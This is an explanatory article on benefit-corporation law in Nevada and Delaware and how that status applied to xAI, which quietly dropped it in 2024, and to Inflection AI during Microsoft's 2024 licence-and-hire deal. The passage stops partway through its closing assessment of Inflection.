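# Benefit-Corporation Status at xAI, Inflection AI and Other AI Companies

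## What does benefit-corporation status require of a company?

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to public benefit and whose directors must consider people other than its shareholders. The form is created by state law, and *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, from New York University's Grunin Center, reports that more than forty US states offer it. Delaware calls its version a public benefit corporation, or PBC, and the press often uses that name for Nevada companies too.

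Several AI companies have become benefit corporations. xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023, took the status in Nevada that year and had dropped it by May 2024. Inflection AI, a chatbot startup, held it when Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has since converted into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). How much these companies committed to by taking the status depends on the statutes, which are strict on some points and require very little on others.

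### What directors of an ordinary company owe

Shareholders put money into a corporation and elect a board of directors to oversee the people who run it. The company's charter (called the articles of incorporation in Nevada and the certificate of incorporation in Delaware) sets out its purpose and the rights of its shares. Because directors manage other people's money, they owe fiduciary duties. Nevada's general corporation statute requires them to act honestly, inform themselves before they decide, and act in the company's interest. Courts presume that they have done so. A director pays damages only if someone rebuts that presumption and proves a breach that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law.

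Power over a startup's board usually lies with its investors. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), the board of a venture-backed company normally answers to the stockholders, and a group of venture firms often holds most of the votes.

Even in an ordinary Nevada company, directors may weigh the interests of employees, suppliers, creditors, customers, the community or society at large, and they need not treat any one group as dominant. The company can therefore turn down money for society's sake. Chambers' *Corporate M&A 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, classes the provision as a "constituency statute". Nobody can sue a board for declining to use this freedom. Benefit-corporation status makes weighing such interests mandatory, and adds an annual report, a narrow kind of lawsuit and a high voting threshold for giving up the status.

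### Neither a nonprofit nor a certified B Corp

A benefit corporation has shareholders, aims to earn profits for them and cannot claim a nonprofit's tax exemption, as Wolters Kluwer's *Benefit corporation FAQs* explains. It pays tax under the same rules as any other corporation, according to the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney in *The ABCs of B Corps*. A nonprofit, by contrast, has no shareholders and loses its exemption if private benefits flow to the people who control it.

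Benefit corporations are also often confused with "B Corps", companies that the nonprofit B Lab certifies for meeting its own standards of social and environmental performance. The certificate has no particular legal status. A benefit corporation does not need one, and the Grunin Center points out that a certified company may or may not be a benefit corporation. The two overlap somewhat because B Lab requires certified companies to take on a legal commitment of their own, as Pioneers Post's *B Corp launches new standards as ‘complete reimagining’ of certification* (2025) reported when B Lab revised its rules. *The new B Corp Standards are here, and they mean (better) business*, on B Lab's Australian site, lists that commitment among the minimum requirements, along with at least twelve months in operation and a risk assessment.

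The main practical difference between B Lab certification and benefit-corporation status is outside checking. B Lab verifies a company's performance before certifying it. Nevada grants the legal status to any corporation that includes the required statement in its articles, and no official checks whether the business does any good.

### Nevada's chapter 78B, step by step

Nevada's rules date from 2013 and are in chapter 78B of the Nevada Revised Statutes, *Benefit Corporations*. A new company becomes a benefit corporation by declaring in its articles that it is one. An existing company must amend its articles, which requires a two-thirds vote of every class of shares, as does giving up the status. A shareholder who dissents from the change to benefit-corporation status can make the company buy back their shares at market value, but the section on giving up the status contains no such right.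 A benefit corporation's articles and bylaws may not limit or override any part of the chapter.

Benefit-corporation status gives a company the added purpose of creating general public benefit, which means a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole, assessed against a third-party standard. There is no numerical threshold for "material". The company may also name a specific public benefit in its articles, such as improving human health or advancing knowledge, but the general one still applies. The company chooses the third-party standard, which must come from a body that has no material financial tie to the company, takes public comments for at least 30 days, and publishes its criteria and the weight it gives each.

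Section 78B.150 sets out the directors' duty. In every decision, including a decision to do nothing, they must consider the effects on:

- the shareholders;
- the workforce of the company, its subsidiaries and its suppliers;
- customers, as beneficiaries of the public purpose;
- the community and society;
- the local and global environment;
- the company's own short-term and long-term interests, which may include staying independent;
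- the company's ability to accomplish its public purposes.

Directors need not put any of these first unless the company has stated that it will give priority to a specific public benefit named in its articles. The chapter requires directors only to "consider" them, and it has no test for how much consideration is enough. Directors also keep the presumption of good faith that protects an ordinary board. They owe no duty to the people the public purpose is meant to help, so patients gain no legal claim on directors if a company's articles promise better human health.

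The chapter requires disclosure mainly through an annual benefit report, under section 78B.170. The report must describe how the company pursued public benefit during the year, how much it created and what hindered it. It must also assess the company's overall social and environmental performance against the third-party standard, explain why the company chose that standard and disclose any connection with the body behind it. The board must state whether, in its opinion, the company failed in any material respect to pursue its public purposes. The company must send the report to shareholders within 120 days of the end of the financial year, or together with its other annual report. It must also post the report on its public website, where it may omit directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information. The company assesses itself against a standard it chose, and nobody has to audit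 or certify the assessment. The chapter does not require the company to file the report with a state agency, but outsiders can check the website to see whether one exists.

If the company fails in these duties, the only lawsuit available is a benefit enforcement proceeding. The claim can be that the company did not pursue its public purpose, that a director or officer breached a duty under the chapter, or that the company did not deliver or post its report. The proceeding can be brought by the company, a director, a shareholder with at least 2 percent of a class or series of shares, the owners of 5 percent or more of a parent company, or anyone else whom the articles or bylaws authorise. All except the company sue "derivatively", meaning on the company's behalf. The list includes no public official, and employees, customers and members of the public can sue only if they fit one of these categories.

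Neither the company nor its directors owe money damages under the chapter for failing to create public benefit. If a court finds that a breach of the chapter was without justification, it may award the plaintiff reasonable expenses, including lawyers' fees, but the chapter provides for no other award.

Under section 78B.120, a company gives up benefit-corporation status by deleting the declaration from its articles. This requires what Nevada calls the minimum status vote, which is at least two-thirds of all the votes that holders of each class or series of shares could cast, including classes that normally have no vote. The company needs the same vote to merge in a way that would end the status, change its specific public benefit, or sell or otherwise dispose of all or substantially all of its property outside the regular course of business.

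### Delaware's version

Delaware's rules, which appear in the Delaware Code under *Public Benefit Corporations*, are shorter and looser. In *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020), the law firm Goodwin called them "less onerous" than those of many other states and gave reporting as one example.

| | Nevada benefit corporation | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
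| Directors' duty | Consider seven listed interests, with no duty to rank them | Balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefits in its charter |
| Report | Every year, to shareholders and on the public website, using a third-party standard | At least every two years, to stockholders; publication and an outside standard are optional |
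| Who may sue | The company, a director, a holder of 2% of a class or series, owners of 5% of a parent, anyone the articles or bylaws authorise | Stockholders who own, alone or together, 2% of all shares; at a listed company, 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less |
| Vote to leave | Two-thirds of all votes in every class and series | A majority of the outstanding voting stock, unless the charter sets a higher bar |

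Delaware's duty to "balance" is easy to meet, although the word sounds stricter than Nevada's "consider". A balancing decision satisfies a director's duties if it is informed, free of personal interest and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Delaware does require a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit, which Nevada leaves optional, and it lacks Nevada's express bar on damages against the company.

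Giving up PBC status used to be harder in Delaware. Until 2020, a PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to delete its public benefit. The Delaware General Assembly's *HB 341*, which the governor signed on July 16, 2020, cut this to a majority. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) noted that the lower threshold also applies to companies becoming PBCs. The text of the act, *Chapter 256*, removed the special voting rule altogether, so PBCs now follow the Delaware Code's ordinary rule for changing a charter, *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*. The board proposes the change, and a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote must approve it. A class of shares votes separately only in listed cases, such as when the amendment would harm that class's special rights. The state's latest package of corporate-law changes, *HB 353* (2026), did not change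 the PBC rules.

### A worked example

Fernley Labs, a hypothetical Nevada benefit corporation, has one million Class A shares, held by its founders and staff, and one million Class B shares, held by investors. Each share carries one vote. The company has posted no benefit report for two years, and two shareholders want to sue.

Ana owns 20,000 Class A shares, which is 1 percent of the company but 2 percent of her class, so she qualifies to sue in Nevada. Ben owns more stock, 15,000 shares in each class, but he does not qualify because he holds only 1.5 percent of each. In Delaware the threshold would be 2 percent of all two million shares, or 40,000. Neither could sue there alone, but they could sue jointly because they hold 50,000 between them. It is less clear whether Nevada lets small holders pool their shares, because its 2 percent rule refers to "a shareholder", whereas its 5 percent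 rule for owners of a parent company refers to a "person or group of persons".

Suppose Ana spends $200,000 on the case and wins. If the judge finds that Fernley had no justification, he or she may order Fernley to repay Ana's reasonable expenses, so at best Ana gets her $200,000 back. A court could presumably also order Fernley to publish the missing reports, though the chapter does not explicitly provide for this. Since suing offers no prospect of profit, people have little reason to do it unless they care about the mission or have some other dispute with the company.

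To end the status, Fernley's management would need two-thirds of each class, which is 666,667 of the one million votes in Class A and the same number in Class B. If all of Class A and 600,000 Class B shares voted yes, the proposal would still fail, even with 80 percent of all shares in favour. Holders of 333,334 shares in either class, about a sixth of the company, can block it just by not voting. If Fernley were a Delaware PBC with the same shares, 1,000,001 of the two million votes would normally be enough, so the founders and staff together would need the vote of only one investor share.

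The Nevada rule protects the mission only to the extent that ownership is spread out. A person with 700,000 shares in each class could end Fernley's status alone, and might not have to call a meeting. Under the general corporation chapter of the Nevada Revised Statutes, shareholders with enough votes can act by signing a written consent, without notice to the rest, unless the articles or bylaws provide otherwise. Chapter 78B does not require a company to announce that it has given up benefit-corporation status, and xAI made no announcement.

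### What the status permits and what it compels

Nevada's benefit-corporation law, chapter 78B, lets a board give up profit for the company's mission. If Fernley's board delayed the sale of a new AI model for six months of further testing at its safety staff's request, losing $25 million in revenue, an investor would have a poor case against it. Under the chapter, creating public benefit is in the company's best interests, and directors do not breach their ordinary duties by weighing the interests the law lists. This adds only a little to the freedom that directors of ordinary Nevada companies already have.

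Suppose instead that the board hears the same staff, discusses the risk and releases the model the next day because it thinks the revenue serves the company's long-term interests. It has very likely complied too, since it considered the public and had no duty to rank the public first. A shareholder with standing to sue would have to overcome a presumption of good faith and show that the directors never really considered the danger, or that the company had stopped pursuing public benefit. The law mostly requires procedure: considering the public, reporting every year and holding a vote before giving up the status. Shareholders still elect the board, and in Nevada two-thirds of the voting power can remove a director.

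A company can bind itself more tightly than the law requires. In Nevada, it can give its specific public benefit priority over the other interests, authorise outsiders in its bylaws to bring enforcement proceedings, or raise the vote required to give up benefit-corporation status above two-thirds. In Delaware, its charter can require public reports, outside certification and a larger majority for giving up the status. These measures are optional, so an outsider cannot tell from the words "benefit corporation" in a company's charter whether it has adopted any of them.

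## What did xAI promise, and how did its status end?

xAI was a benefit corporation for about a year. The news that it had the status came from a journalist who had found a filing, and more than fifteen months passed between the end of the status and the first report that it was gone. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, uncovered the Nevada filings that showed the change, and CNBC published the story in August 2025.

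| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 9, 2023 | xAI incorporates in Nevada as an ordinary for-profit company, X.AI Corp. |
| Second half of April 2023 (probable) | It becomes a benefit corporation |
| Late December 2023 | The press first reports the status |
| By May 9, 2024 | The status has ended |
| May 26, 2024 | xAI announces a $6 billion funding round |
| November 14, 2024 | xAI joins Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI as "a Nevada benefit corporation" |
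| March 2025 | xAI, by now an ordinary corporation, merges with X, Musk's social network |
| May 22, 2025 | A new version of the complaint repeats the description |
| August 25, 2025 | LASST and CNBC disclose that the status ended in 2024 |
| 2026 | SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquires xAI, and the name SpaceXAI comes into use |

### When the status began

Published accounts differ by seven months on when xAI became a benefit corporation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, dates the charter amendment to April 2023. The Information, which first reported the story, cited "a late November filing".

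State records show that xAI had not yet become a benefit corporation on the evening of April 14, 2023. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page printed from Nevada's business portal that evening, lists only two documents for X.AI Corp., both dated March 9. One is a set of articles for an ordinary for-profit company.

April is the better-supported date, because the institute describes the amendment itself and draws on LASST's work with the filings. The November filing may be consistent with that date. The Information wrote that xAI "has been organized" as a benefit corporation according to that filing, which may only have repeated a status xAI already had. Companies often restate their articles for other reasons, such as issuing new kinds of shares, and the restated text would include the earlier declaration. If the April date is right, xAI spent five to seven weeks as an ordinary company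 before becoming a benefit corporation.

Musk, the company's founder, was the only director xAI listed when it incorporated, so at least at first he alone had the board's duty to weigh society's interests against the shareholders'.

### What the charter promised

xAI's stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment", considered as a whole, as Gizmodo quoted it from the Nevada filing. These words closely track Nevada's definition of general public benefit, which every benefit corporation in the state must pursue anyway. The quoted purpose does not mention AI, safety or science. Nor does it include xAI's advertised mission, to "understand the universe".

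Nobody has reported that xAI named a specific public benefit or put one ahead of other interests, so it seems to have promised only the legal minimum.

Some press coverage made the commitment sound stronger than it was. A benefit corporation assesses its own compliance, using an outside standard that it picks, but The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider do this every year. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* said the form would let xAI pay less attention to its obligations to shareholders, although directors must also consider shareholders' interests. The coverage came at a useful time for xAI, which had just begun rolling out its chatbot, Grok, and had disclosed plans to raise at least $1 billion.

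### The missing report

Nevada requires benefit corporations to produce an annual benefit report, the duty outsiders can check most easily. CNBC reported that xAI delivered none. A summary of the story on the video site Dailymotion mentions experts who noted that xAI never published one.

Whether xAI missed a required report depends on when its financial year ended. If it matched the calendar year, the 120-day limit for the 2023 report ran out on April 29, 2024, and xAI missed one report before its benefit-corporation status ended, which had happened by May 9. If the financial year ended on March 31, the first report would have been due in late July, when xAI was no longer a benefit corporation and didn't have to produce one. Nevada also lets a company send the report with any other annual report to shareholders, which could have changed the due date.

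xAI might have dropped its benefit-corporation status in early May to avoid reporting, or to simplify its charter before a $6 billion funding round. The timing does not prove either motive. xAI never told the public which outside standard it would use to measure its "material positive impact", and the phrase means very little without one.

### Who voted for the exit, and who could have sued

The tally of the vote to end the status is not public. Nevada required approval by two-thirds of each class and series of shares, so either Musk held two-thirds of each and could have decided alone, or other shareholders voted with him. If outside investors had their own series, the holders of at least two-thirds of it must have agreed.

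The company gave up the status before it issued the new shares, which made the vote easier to win. Each new series of shares gets its own vote on giving up the status, so if the funding round created a new series, waiting would have meant getting the new investors' consent too. Those investors had probably read the charter before they paid and knew they were buying into an ordinary corporation, but the public was not notified.

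Few of the people whom Nevada allows to sue were likely to do so while xAI held the status. The board would normally have decided whether the company sued, and Musk was the only director listed at the start. The others who could sue were mainly shareholders with at least 2 percent of a class or series. In a $6 billion round sold as a single series, 2 percent is $120 million of stock. An investor with that much money in the company would have had easier ways to get Musk's attention, and a lawsuit would have risked its relationship with him for a remedy worth little more than its legal fees.

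Nevada is also a difficult place to sue a board on any grounds. Michal Barzuza, a law professor interviewed by CNBC, pointed to the weakness of shareholder lawsuits there. Nevada law already protects directors from most claims, and benefit enforcement adds only a narrow one. Shareholders of a Delaware PBC would not have had much stronger claims over public benefit, but they could have relied on directors' ordinary duties, which are stronger in Delaware.

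### A label that stayed in use

xAI joined Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI six months after giving up the status. Musk and Zilis (2024), in *Verified First Amended Complaint*, named the company on the first page as "a Nevada benefit corporation" and twice more in the text as a public benefit corporation. Shivon Zilis, the co-plaintiff, is a former OpenAI director. A "verified" complaint is one whose facts a party swears to.

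Describing xAI as a public benefit corporation helped the plaintiffs' story, though their legal claims did not obviously depend on the description. They accused OpenAI of abandoning a charitable mission for profit, and said xAI was suing so that AI would develop "in a safe and responsible manner for all stakeholders and society at large". An ordinary for-profit rival could have brought the competition claims too, but it would have been less credible in saying it spoke for society.

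*Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025) repeated this description on May 22, 2025. According to its first footnote, the judge had limited what the plaintiffs could change, so their lawyers carried over nearly all of the earlier text. That may explain the error in May 2025, but not in November 2024, when xAI first became a plaintiff and the lawyers had to describe it from scratch. The likeliest explanation is that nobody told them xAI had given up its benefit-corporation status. Musk's lawyer appeared unaware of the change as late as May 2025, according to the Dailymotion summary. Even so, somebody at xAI had arranged the change, and the company left the error in its court papers for months.

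xAI's opponent, OpenAI (2025), made the same mistake in the counterclaims it filed on April 9, which called xAI a public benefit corporation formed under Nevada law. Fortune (2025) listed xAI with Anthropic among AI companies that had chosen the form. In a Harvard law journal that spring, Fan and Nguyen still attributed xAI's corporate structure to concern about AI safety. *From Algorithms to Altruism*, a law firm's note on JD Supra, discussed the risks and rewards of xAI's "benefit corporation strategy", apparently after the strategy had ended.

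For the twenty months between the first press reports in December 2023 and the disclosure in August 2025, the public had reason to think xAI was a benefit corporation, but it was one for fewer than five of those months. Anyone could have learned this from the filings, but lawyers, journalists and academics with good reason to care evidently did not check them.

Three days after the disclosure, xAI's *Complaint* (2025) in a trade-secrets case against Xuechen Li described X.AI Corp. as "a Nevada corporation". That description would also fit a benefit corporation, so it is only weak evidence that xAI's lawyers had taken note of the disclosure. By July 2026, slides for a law course reflected the correction, listing xAI as a standard corporation (Gadinis, 2026).

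### The Musk v. OpenAI trial

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* pointed out that xAI dropped the status while he was in litigation with OpenAI. When his case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, OpenAI's lawyers had an obvious chance to ask why xAI had given up a public-benefit commitment while its founder was suing a rival for doing something similar.

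OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Musk said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk too. The next day, Savitt had him confirm that xAI was a for-profit business and had not open-sourced its latest models, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Neither account mentions that xAI had once been a benefit corporation, and the subject may never have come up.

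Musk did have a consistent answer available. Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* reports that when his own lawyer asked why he had set up xAI as a for-profit, he replied that a founder may choose either form but may not start a nonprofit and then convert it. By that principle xAI did nothing wrong, since a benefit corporation is a for-profit company and xAI had never taken charitable donations as a nonprofit. The principle also implies that benefit-corporation status was never much of a commitment. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

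### Was the status only for publicity?

LASST believes xAI used the status for publicity and then abandoned it. xAI did not respond when CNBC asked about the change, so there is no company account to compare with LASST's.

The missing report, the unannounced exit and the later use of the label in court all fit LASST's reading, but the way the status became public fits it less well. The Information reported the status as an exclusive, based on a state filing, and described xAI as secretive. A company that wanted the status mainly for its image would more likely have announced it in April 2023 and had the credit for eight months longer.

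Another possible explanation is that investors about to put in $6 billion preferred a conventional company, whose directors have no extra interests to consider and which can merge or change its form with fewer votes. The JD Supra note raised the question of whether investors in companies like xAI were "overlooking the risks" of the benefit form, so lawyers were at least discussing the concern. However, no investor has said publicly that it asked xAI to give up the status. Musk may also have adopted the status sincerely in 2023, when the company was a few weeks old, and decided a year later that it was no longer worth the trouble. The filings do not show which of these explanations is right.

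### What the SpaceX takeover changed

xAI was no longer a benefit corporation when SpaceX acquired it. The acquisition has made the company's name confusing. Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit* names the defendant in a current case as X.AI Corp., while Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026) calls it SpaceXAI. X.AI Corp. therefore still appears to exist as a separate legal entity owned by SpaceX.

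If xAI had kept the status, the two-thirds vote would also have applied to any merger that ended it, making the deals of 2025 and 2026 harder to do quietly. If xAI had instead remained a benefit corporation inside SpaceX, anyone owning 5 percent or more of SpaceX could have sued over xAI's public-benefit duties. That would have added a very small and wealthy group of possible plaintiffs.

### The Memphis-area gas turbines

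xAI's data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, are a good test of whether the status would have made any practical difference, because they set the company's interest in speed directly against its neighbours' interest in clean air. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, an opinion piece that still calls xAI a public benefit corporation, cites the supercomputer it built near a predominantly Black neighbourhood in Memphis as evidence that the form is "ethics-washing".

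On April 14, 2026, the civil-rights organisation NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech, over turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, that power a second data centre, Colossus 2. According to *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies installed and ran 27 natural gas turbines between August and December 2025 without the required air permits or the best available pollution controls. xAI had been an ordinary corporation for more than a year by then.

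If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, its directors would have had to consider the neighbours before installing the turbines. They could then have decided that waiting for another source of power would take too long and installed the turbines anyway, very probably without breaking Nevada's benefit-corporation law.

The annual report might have helped the neighbours a little. If xAI used the calendar year, its report on 2025 would have been due by April 30, 2026, about two weeks after the NAACP sued. xAI would have had to assess its environmental performance in the report against an outside standard and state whether the board thought the company had failed to pursue its public purpose. The neighbours could have quoted the report, but they could not have sued over it unless they owned enough stock or xAI's articles or bylaws gave them the right.

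The Clean Air Act, a federal law, lets private citizens sue polluters. The plaintiffs have to show that the turbines needed permits and did not have them. They do not need a stake in the company or evidence of what its directors were thinking. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a press release from an environmental law group, calls such suits "an essential backstop" for communities when regulators fail to act.

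The Justice Department tried to end this suit, claiming it could dismiss the case on its own authority. On October 19, 2026, Judge Debra Brown rejected that claim but allowed the department to take part in the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

Brown then denied xAI's own motion to dismiss in an opinion released on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her findings that the plaintiffs have standing under the act, that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, and that letting citizens enforce the law does not violate the Constitution. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) also reported her finding that the plaintiffs have standing, which residents would have lacked under Nevada's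 benefit-corporation law.

xAI has also asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to pause the case, and told it that the US military relies on Grok for targeting. The October rulings let the lawsuit go forward but did not decide whether xAI broke the Clean Air Act.

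## Did Inflection AI's status matter when Microsoft hired its staff?

xAI gave up its status and kept its business. At Inflection AI the reverse happened: in March 2024 it lost its chief executive, its chief scientist and almost everyone who had built its product, yet remained a public benefit corporation.

### What Inflection promised

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. Suleyman had co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, Simonyan was a leading researcher, and Hoffman was a venture capitalist on Microsoft's board. In May 2023 they released their product, Pi, a free consumer chatbot that they advertised as much for its emotional intelligence as for its knowledge.

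Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023), in *An Inflection point*, wrote that benefit-corporation status legally obliged them to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a specific public benefit. The benefit they quoted was to develop products that "harness the power of AI to improve human well-being and productivity", while respecting individual freedoms, working for the common good and benefiting current and future generations. The founders called the status a "modest step in the right direction" and said it would help keep their values in mind.

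Inflection's purpose is more specific than xAI's because it mentions AI, but it does not commit the company to any product, type of customer or safety practice. Selling software to businesses fits under "productivity". Inflection's better-known slogan about creating a personal intelligence for everyone is not part of the purpose the founders quoted. The company could therefore shift its focus from consumers to businesses without changing its charter.

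Neither Inflection's website nor any public filing found so far names the state where it incorporated. The state is very likely Delaware, because the founders' description of their duty follows Delaware's balancing rule almost word for word, and "public benefit corporation" is Delaware's name for the form.

No published benefit report has turned up either. Delaware lets a PBC send its biennial report only to stockholders. If Inflection was a PBC from its founding, its first report would have been due around March 2024, the month of the Microsoft deal. It is unknown whether stockholders received one.

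### What Microsoft paid for

Inflection raised $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation in June 2023, bringing its total funding to more than $1.5 billion. By that autumn, Hoffman and Suleyman were discussing the company's uncertain future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI's 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025).

On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan. Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024) reported that most of Inflection's 70 employees went with them. Microsoft paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models, a figure both companies confirmed to Fast Company. It paid a further $33 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring. This was a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company hires a startup's staff and licenses its technology without buying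 the company.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, investigated the deal and published the fullest account of its terms. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft also enlarged its existing line of credit to Inflection, lifted restrictions on how Inflection could use the money, and agreed to lend back some of the hired staff temporarily to provide technical support.

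Much of the money went to investors, who also kept their shares. Hu and Varghese reported in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that Inflection was using the licence fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors one and a half times what they had put in. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* reports a return of $1.10 or $1.50 per dollar invested, and says Inflection would add some of its own cash. Repaying all $1.5 billion invested at the lower rate would take $1.65 billion, about a billion more than Microsoft's payment, so either Inflection's own contribution was very large or some investors were left out.

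Sean White became chief executive of the remaining company. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) said that the company would now build custom models for commercial customers, that Hoffman would stay on the board, and that there would be no immediate changes to Pi.

### Which steps needed a shareholder vote?

Delaware requires a stockholder vote for most mergers, sales of all or substantially all of a company's assets, and changes to its charter. Since 2020 it has not required PBCs to hold any extra vote. The table is based on the assumptions that Inflection is a Delaware company and that its charter and investor agreements, which are not public, added no voting rights.

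| Step | Stockholder vote? | Did directors have to balance the public benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees resign and join Microsoft | No | No, because each employee decides |
| Inflection waives claims over the hiring | No | Yes |
| Inflection grants a non-exclusive licence | Probably not | Yes |
| Inflection pays its investors | Normally no | Yes |
| Inflection turns to business customers | No, if the new business fits its stated purpose | Yes |

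The licence is the only step where the need for a stockholder vote is open to much argument. A stockholder could have argued that Inflection was in effect selling the business by licensing all of its technology to Microsoft while Microsoft hired nearly all of its staff. Delaware courts consider whether a sale covers assets vital to the company and substantially affects its purpose. But Inflection still owned its technology and could license it to anyone else, and employees are not property that a company can sell. A court would probably have found that no vote was necessary.

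A licence-and-hire deal can therefore give a buyer most of what it wants from an acquisition without a vote by the startup's shareholders. But the CMA found that Inflection's equity holders had agreed to waive claims against Microsoft, and that Microsoft made the waiver a condition of its job offers. The published decision does not make clear whether every holder signed. Those who did would presumably have voted for a merger on similar terms, and Delaware normally requires only a majority to approve one.

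Avoiding a vote was probably not the main reason for the deal's structure. Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection is the most...*, pointed to antitrust, writing that it was "impossible to imagine" Microsoft buying Inflection without a regulatory challenge. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark.

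### What the directors had to weigh, and who could have objected

Inflection's board could not have forced anyone to stay. The company is based in California, which voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The board could bargain with the licence and the waiver, which Microsoft wanted partly as protection against lawsuits. Microsoft told the CMA that the licence let the former Inflection staff use their know-how without that risk, and Siegler, a technology writer, described possible suits by Inflection's investors as one reason for the payment. If the board had refused, the staff could still have left, and Inflection would not have received the $653 million.

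Accepting Microsoft's deal was easy to defend under Delaware's lenient standard, because it brought in money, left Inflection with its technology and kept Pi running. The payout to investors is harder to reconcile with the public benefit, since Inflection could have spent that money on its products, but the directors were entitled to give weight to stockholders' financial interests.

A conflict-of-interest claim would have been more promising than one about the public benefit, because Delaware's standard does not protect directors who have a personal interest in the decision. Hoffman sat on both companies' boards, and Suleyman was about to take a senior job at Microsoft. Robison wrote that Hoffman would no doubt have had to recuse himself from an outright acquisition. It is not publicly known whether he recused himself from this deal or which directors approved it.

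Little else is known about the board's deliberations. The CMA's footnotes cite a letter of intent dated March 1, less than three weeks before the announcement. A source whose name the CMA withheld told it that Inflection had considered other ideas, including a model based on business customers, before concluding that the deal was "the right thing to do". The published decision does not mention that Inflection was a PBC, but this is not evidence that the board ignored its duty, because the CMA was investigating competition and had no reason to ask.

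Under Delaware law, stockholders could sue over the balancing duty only if they held at least 2 percent of the company's stock, worth roughly $80 million at Inflection's 2023 valuation. Investors with that much stock were the most likely to be getting their money back with a profit. They had waived claims against Microsoft, but it is unclear whether they also waived claims against Inflection's directors. Pi's users, who numbered millions a week by Inflection's count, had no right to sue under PBC law.

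### Why merger law reached the deal

The CMA opened its formal inquiry on July 16, 2024, and cleared the deal on September 4 (CMA, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024), although it classed the deal as a merger.

Under British law, a merger happens when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, whichever legal entity carries them out. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", the kind any employer can find on the open market. It said that employees had decided individually whether to accept its offers, that no minimum number had to accept, and that Inflection still controlled Pi and its technology.

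The CMA looked instead at whether the team's work had continued after the move. Microsoft had obtained a team with established projects, shared know-how and its own ways of working, and the team was continuing Inflection's consumer AI development at Microsoft. Hiring the same number of engineers separately would not have given Microsoft such a team. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how were enough to count as an enterprise even without the licence. It also noted that Inflection's new staff needed help from their predecessors after the deal.

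The CMA also had to show that the two businesses together supplied at least a quarter of some service in the UK. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, and put the combined share of visits to a selection of chatbot websites at 60 to 70 percent. Pi contributed no more than 5 percentage points of that share and ranked tenth of 14 chatbots. The CMA cleared the deal because Pi was so weak that rivals barely noticed it, and losing it as an independent competitor would not substantially reduce competition.

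The deal fell within merger control even though the licence was non-exclusive. By contrast, as the law firm Weil explains, non-exclusive agreements were central to the CMA's finding that Google lacked material influence over its partner Anthropic, whose team had not moved to Google.

PBC law applies to a corporation, and Inflection's corporation kept its charter and shareholders after the deal. Merger law could also cover the move of staff and their work to Microsoft. A public authority enforces merger law and can demand internal documents, whereas enforcement of the balancing duty depends on large stockholders being willing to sue. But the CMA's job was to protect competition, so it might have had to clear the deal even if it found that the deal harmed Pi's public mission.

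### Did the status fail, or was it never tested?

The case that benefit-corporation status failed at Inflection is that the legal obligation had little effect on the people who had announced it. About a year after the announcement, two of the three founders and most of their team were working for Microsoft, which has no such obligation. The Information called what remained of Inflection "a shell of its former self". If Inflection's mission was to build a personal AI for everyone, the people best able to do that were now doing it for an ordinary corporation.

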